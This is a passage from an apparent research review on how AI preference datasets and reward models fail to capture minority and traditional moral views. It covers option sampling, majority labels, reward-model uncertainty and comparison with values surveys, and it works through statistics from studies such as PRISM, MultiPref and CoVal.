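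### When the options leave people out

A preference dataset can't record a position that none of its options expresses, even if many participants hold it. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from a survey and an experiment that Zhang and colleagues ran before collecting their dataset, though they studied broad values rather than rare positions.

They used two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel found in the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values for decades. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and gender equality.

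YouGov recruited 15,000 adults, 3,000 in each of the five countries, to match the population in age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for productivity tips, and chose among four answers. For 70% of the requests, two of the answers leaned towards opposite ends of one of these two dimensions and a third was balanced. The fourth was always the default answer of Llama 3.3, a Meta model. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had another model, GPT-4o, judge which values their responses expressed.

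People's average scores were spread widely around the balanced middle in all five countries. The models' English responses leaned almost entirely towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and only 41% of people had scores within the models' range. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented responses.

The 41% is less reliable than it looks because it rests on few choices per person. The researchers excluded every choice of the default answer, since that answer usually leaned the same way as one of the other three and so gave that side two of the four answers. But Americans chose the default 61% of the time, and even Indians chose it 35% of the time. An American saw about 14 sets of answers on the two dimensions, so excluding the defaults leaves only five or six choices, or fewer than three per dimension. With so few, people with the same tendencies would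 still get very different scores.

The survey shows that many people sometimes prefer a traditional or survival-oriented answer when they can choose one. Among the choices the researchers counted, people picked those answers about as often as the opposite ones. The survey doesn't show that 59% of people disliked the models' answers, and it probably overstates how much people differ from one another.

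In most preference datasets, people who favor traditional or survival-oriented answers would rarely get the chance to choose one, because researchers usually create the options by drawing several answers at random from one or more models. Zhang and colleagues drew four answers to each request and report that 60–80% of the sets contained no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one. Elsewhere in the paper, they give averages of 85% without a traditional answer and 70% without a survival-oriented one. For the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o produced four versions of the same friendly reply. Sampling words more randomly did not reliably make the values more varied. All 21 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

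The researchers asked a model to write all four answers at once and told it that the answers should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a second answer of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither kind of value.

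### What a model can learn from similar options

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much the options matter for training. They made three datasets from about 6,000 opening messages in PRISM. One had four random answers per message from a single model, another had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the last had answers that a single model wrote to differ from one another. In each dataset, GPT-4o replaced the human rater and picked the answer that best fitted a given value.

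They used these choices to train chatbots and had GPT-4o compare each trained chatbot with the original. The table shows how often the trained chatbot's response fitted the value better, for a small Llama model trained with direct preference optimization, a common method. A result of 50% means training changed nothing.

| Value | Random answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Deliberately different answers from one model |
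| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Some of the results in the middle column are clearly above 50%, so the paper's conclusion that standard methods cannot learn these preferences from PRISM's answers is slightly too strong. The claim that different answers helped every method with every value isn't quite right either, because the small model did worse on survival values with the different answers (43%) than with PRISM's (49%) when the researchers showed it ten examples instead of training it. But the overall pattern is clear, and the gains from training are large.

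In the experiment, GPT-4o was the only rater and chose by the same value every time, so the training data contained no disagreement and few careless answers. A chatbot trained on PRISM's answers still learned little about traditional values. Adding more raters with traditional values would not have helped, because they would have chosen from the same answers.

On 120 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o scored 86% for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension. Because it both chose the answers and graded the results, its errors affect what "traditional" means here more than the comparison between the three datasets.

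The same problem limits what can be learned about rare positions. Suppose ten people judge four model answers to a question about getting rid of ants, 1% of people object to killing ants, and one in 50 model answers spares them. The chance that at least one rater objects is 9.6%, and the chance that at least one answer spares the ants is 7.8%, so both happen on only 0.7% of such items. Using 300 raters per item would raise that share to 7.4%, but no number of raters could raise it above 7.8%. Adding an ant-sparing answer to every item would raise it to 9.6% with the original ten raters.

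A model asked for diverse values may still not write an ant-sparing answer. Even with that instruction, 40% of the sets had no answer expressing traditional values, which are common enough to form one end of a main dimension in a world survey. If the sets often leave out values that many people share, they probably leave out positions held by one person in 100 even more often, but this experiment didn't test that.

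### What majority labels remove

The developer also needs to know how the researchers handled disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the analysis that Xu and colleagues cited in the first section, covers two datasets. In MultiPref, four people judged each of 10,000 pairs of answers, and they clearly disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each of 12,000 pairs, and they clearly disagreed on 24%.

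Users of the original releases could not see this, because both contained only combined labels. HelpSteer2's main release also left out the pairs with the most disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues worked with the creators of both datasets to publish the individual answers.

They then trained reward models on MultiPref's majority labels and measured their confidence on new pairs. On average, a model gave its preferred answer a 79% chance of winning on pairs where the raters agreed and an 80% chance on pairs that divided them. A chatbot trained with such a model would therefore get the same push towards one side whether or not people agreed. AI judges have the same fault. A widely used one picked a winner on 73% of the pairs where raters agreed and 74% of the divided ones.

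Fixing this requires publishing every individual answer, but that isn't enough. When the researchers trained the same kind of reward model on all the answers, its average confidence fell to 67% for pairs on which raters agreed and 66% for pairs on which they were divided, so it had become less confident on both without learning which pairs divide people.

A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, described by an average and a variance, did help. The researchers tested whether this model and a standard one trained on majority labels could tell a pair of answers that sharply divided people from another pair. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The standard model scored 46% on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, while the new one scored 62% and 58%. The new model was just as good at predicting which answer people preferred.

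That is a modest improvement, and most of the disagreements were about length, format and other matters of style. The improvement may not carry over to rare moral positions, because an average and a variance can't identify a small minority. Suppose 99% of people give an answer 9 out of 10 and 1% give it 0. The average is 8.91 and the variance is 0.80. Both would be the same if 36% gave it 10, 19% gave it 9 and 45% gave it 8. A developer would probably want to know that one person in 100 finds an answer completely unacceptable, but this kind of model could not show it.

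More recent datasets make it easier to study disagreement. Community Alignment records each person's choices separately and has at least ten people on some prompts, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe as a first for general preference data. Ten is still very few for estimating how common a rare position is. If one person in ten chooses an unusual answer, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of the population who would choose it runs from 0.3% to 45%.

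### What a summary leaves out

What a developer can learn from CoVal depends on which version they download. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and many of the criteria conflict. The short version, called the core, has at most four criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues made it by merging similar criteria and keeping the highest-rated compatible ones. They acknowledge that the core often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants.

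One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion calls for Islamic context and another calls for avoiding moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it. The core has neither criterion; it calls for a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

The usual test of quality barely detects this loss. The researchers used each version to score new answers and compared the resulting order with people's average ranking. The full version ordered 75% of the pairs correctly, and the core ordered 76% correctly. Those numbers alone would give a developer no reason to prefer the full version, although it contains many more minority views.

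The full version's scoring rule is also unusually generous to those views. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people gave an average rating of 5. This would preserve jokes as well as rare moral positions, although the researchers first removed unclear and irrelevant criteria, along with some that they considered too subjective to apply.

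Free text can also contain positions that the choices in the same dataset miss. Before talking to the chatbots, PRISM's 1,500 participants described in their own words how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* sorted these descriptions by the values they mentioned. Almost half the participants asked for truthfulness, but 13 values had between one and five supporters each. Five people asked for devoutness and one for honouring elders, traditional values that the models' answers would rarely have offered them.

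These counts are rough. Two independent coders had an agreement of 0.49 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so a different coder might have found ten devout people or none. The coders also used a nearly fixed list of values, which can't reveal new ones. Nobody asked for forgiveness, but the descriptions averaged only 40 words, so some participants may care about it without having thought to mention it. The developer can at least recode the text to look for values that a fixed set of answer options might have left out.

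### Comparing a dataset with a survey

Researchers have shown that models' answers often leave out traditional and survival values and that majority labels hide disagreement, but not that any particular rare moral position is missing from PRISM or Community Alignment. The claim that one is missing is an inference from the size of the rater pools, who joined them and how the researchers made the options. A developer could partly test this inference by comparing the raters' moral views with those in a probability survey, but such comparisons seem uncommon.

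Agarwal and colleagues built a preference dataset from a survey. They took 2,000 respondents from the Integrated Values Survey, 100 from each of 20 countries, and used language models to turn their answers into about 500,000 comparisons between chatbot responses. They kept the respondents' views as they found them, including those of people who think bribery is justifiable.

They then checked how much of the original information remained for five of the countries. A simple program identified a person's country 89% of the time from the survey answers and 78% of the time from the comparisons, compared with 20% by guessing. Training removed much more of the information. Chatbots trained on different countries' data kept only about 18% of the differences between those countries, or 30% with another training method.

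PLURAL avoids the bias of opt-in pools, but its 500,000 comparisons represent only 2,000 survey respondents. With only 100 people from each country, many positions held by 1% of a country's population will be missing from its data. Using the whole survey, which has about 1,700 respondents per country, would help with the positions its fixed questions cover.

A developer could instead check an existing pool by asking its raters some moral questions from a probability survey. Suppose 5% of the public hold some position, but only 30 of 1,500 raters (2%) do. By the participation formula from the section on reaching holders, people with that position joined at about 39% of everyone else's rate, with a 95% interval from 26% to 56%. The developer could use that rate to correct estimates for similar positions that the survey didn't cover, if it assumes their holders are equally reluctant to join.

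This works only for positions common enough for the survey to measure. National samples in the Integrated Values Survey typically have at least 1,200 people. If 0.4% of a population holds a position, a sample of 1,200 would include about five of those people, which is too few to show whether the rater pool underrepresents that position.

For rarer positions, the developer can test the answer options directly. It could recruit ten people who object to killing insects, for example through Jain temples, and give them the dataset's items about pest control. If all ten say that no answer expresses their view, the 95% interval for the share of similar people who would say the same runs from 69% to 100%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did something similar in a pilot study with about 1,000 members of the public, who could describe a better answer if none of the options fitted.
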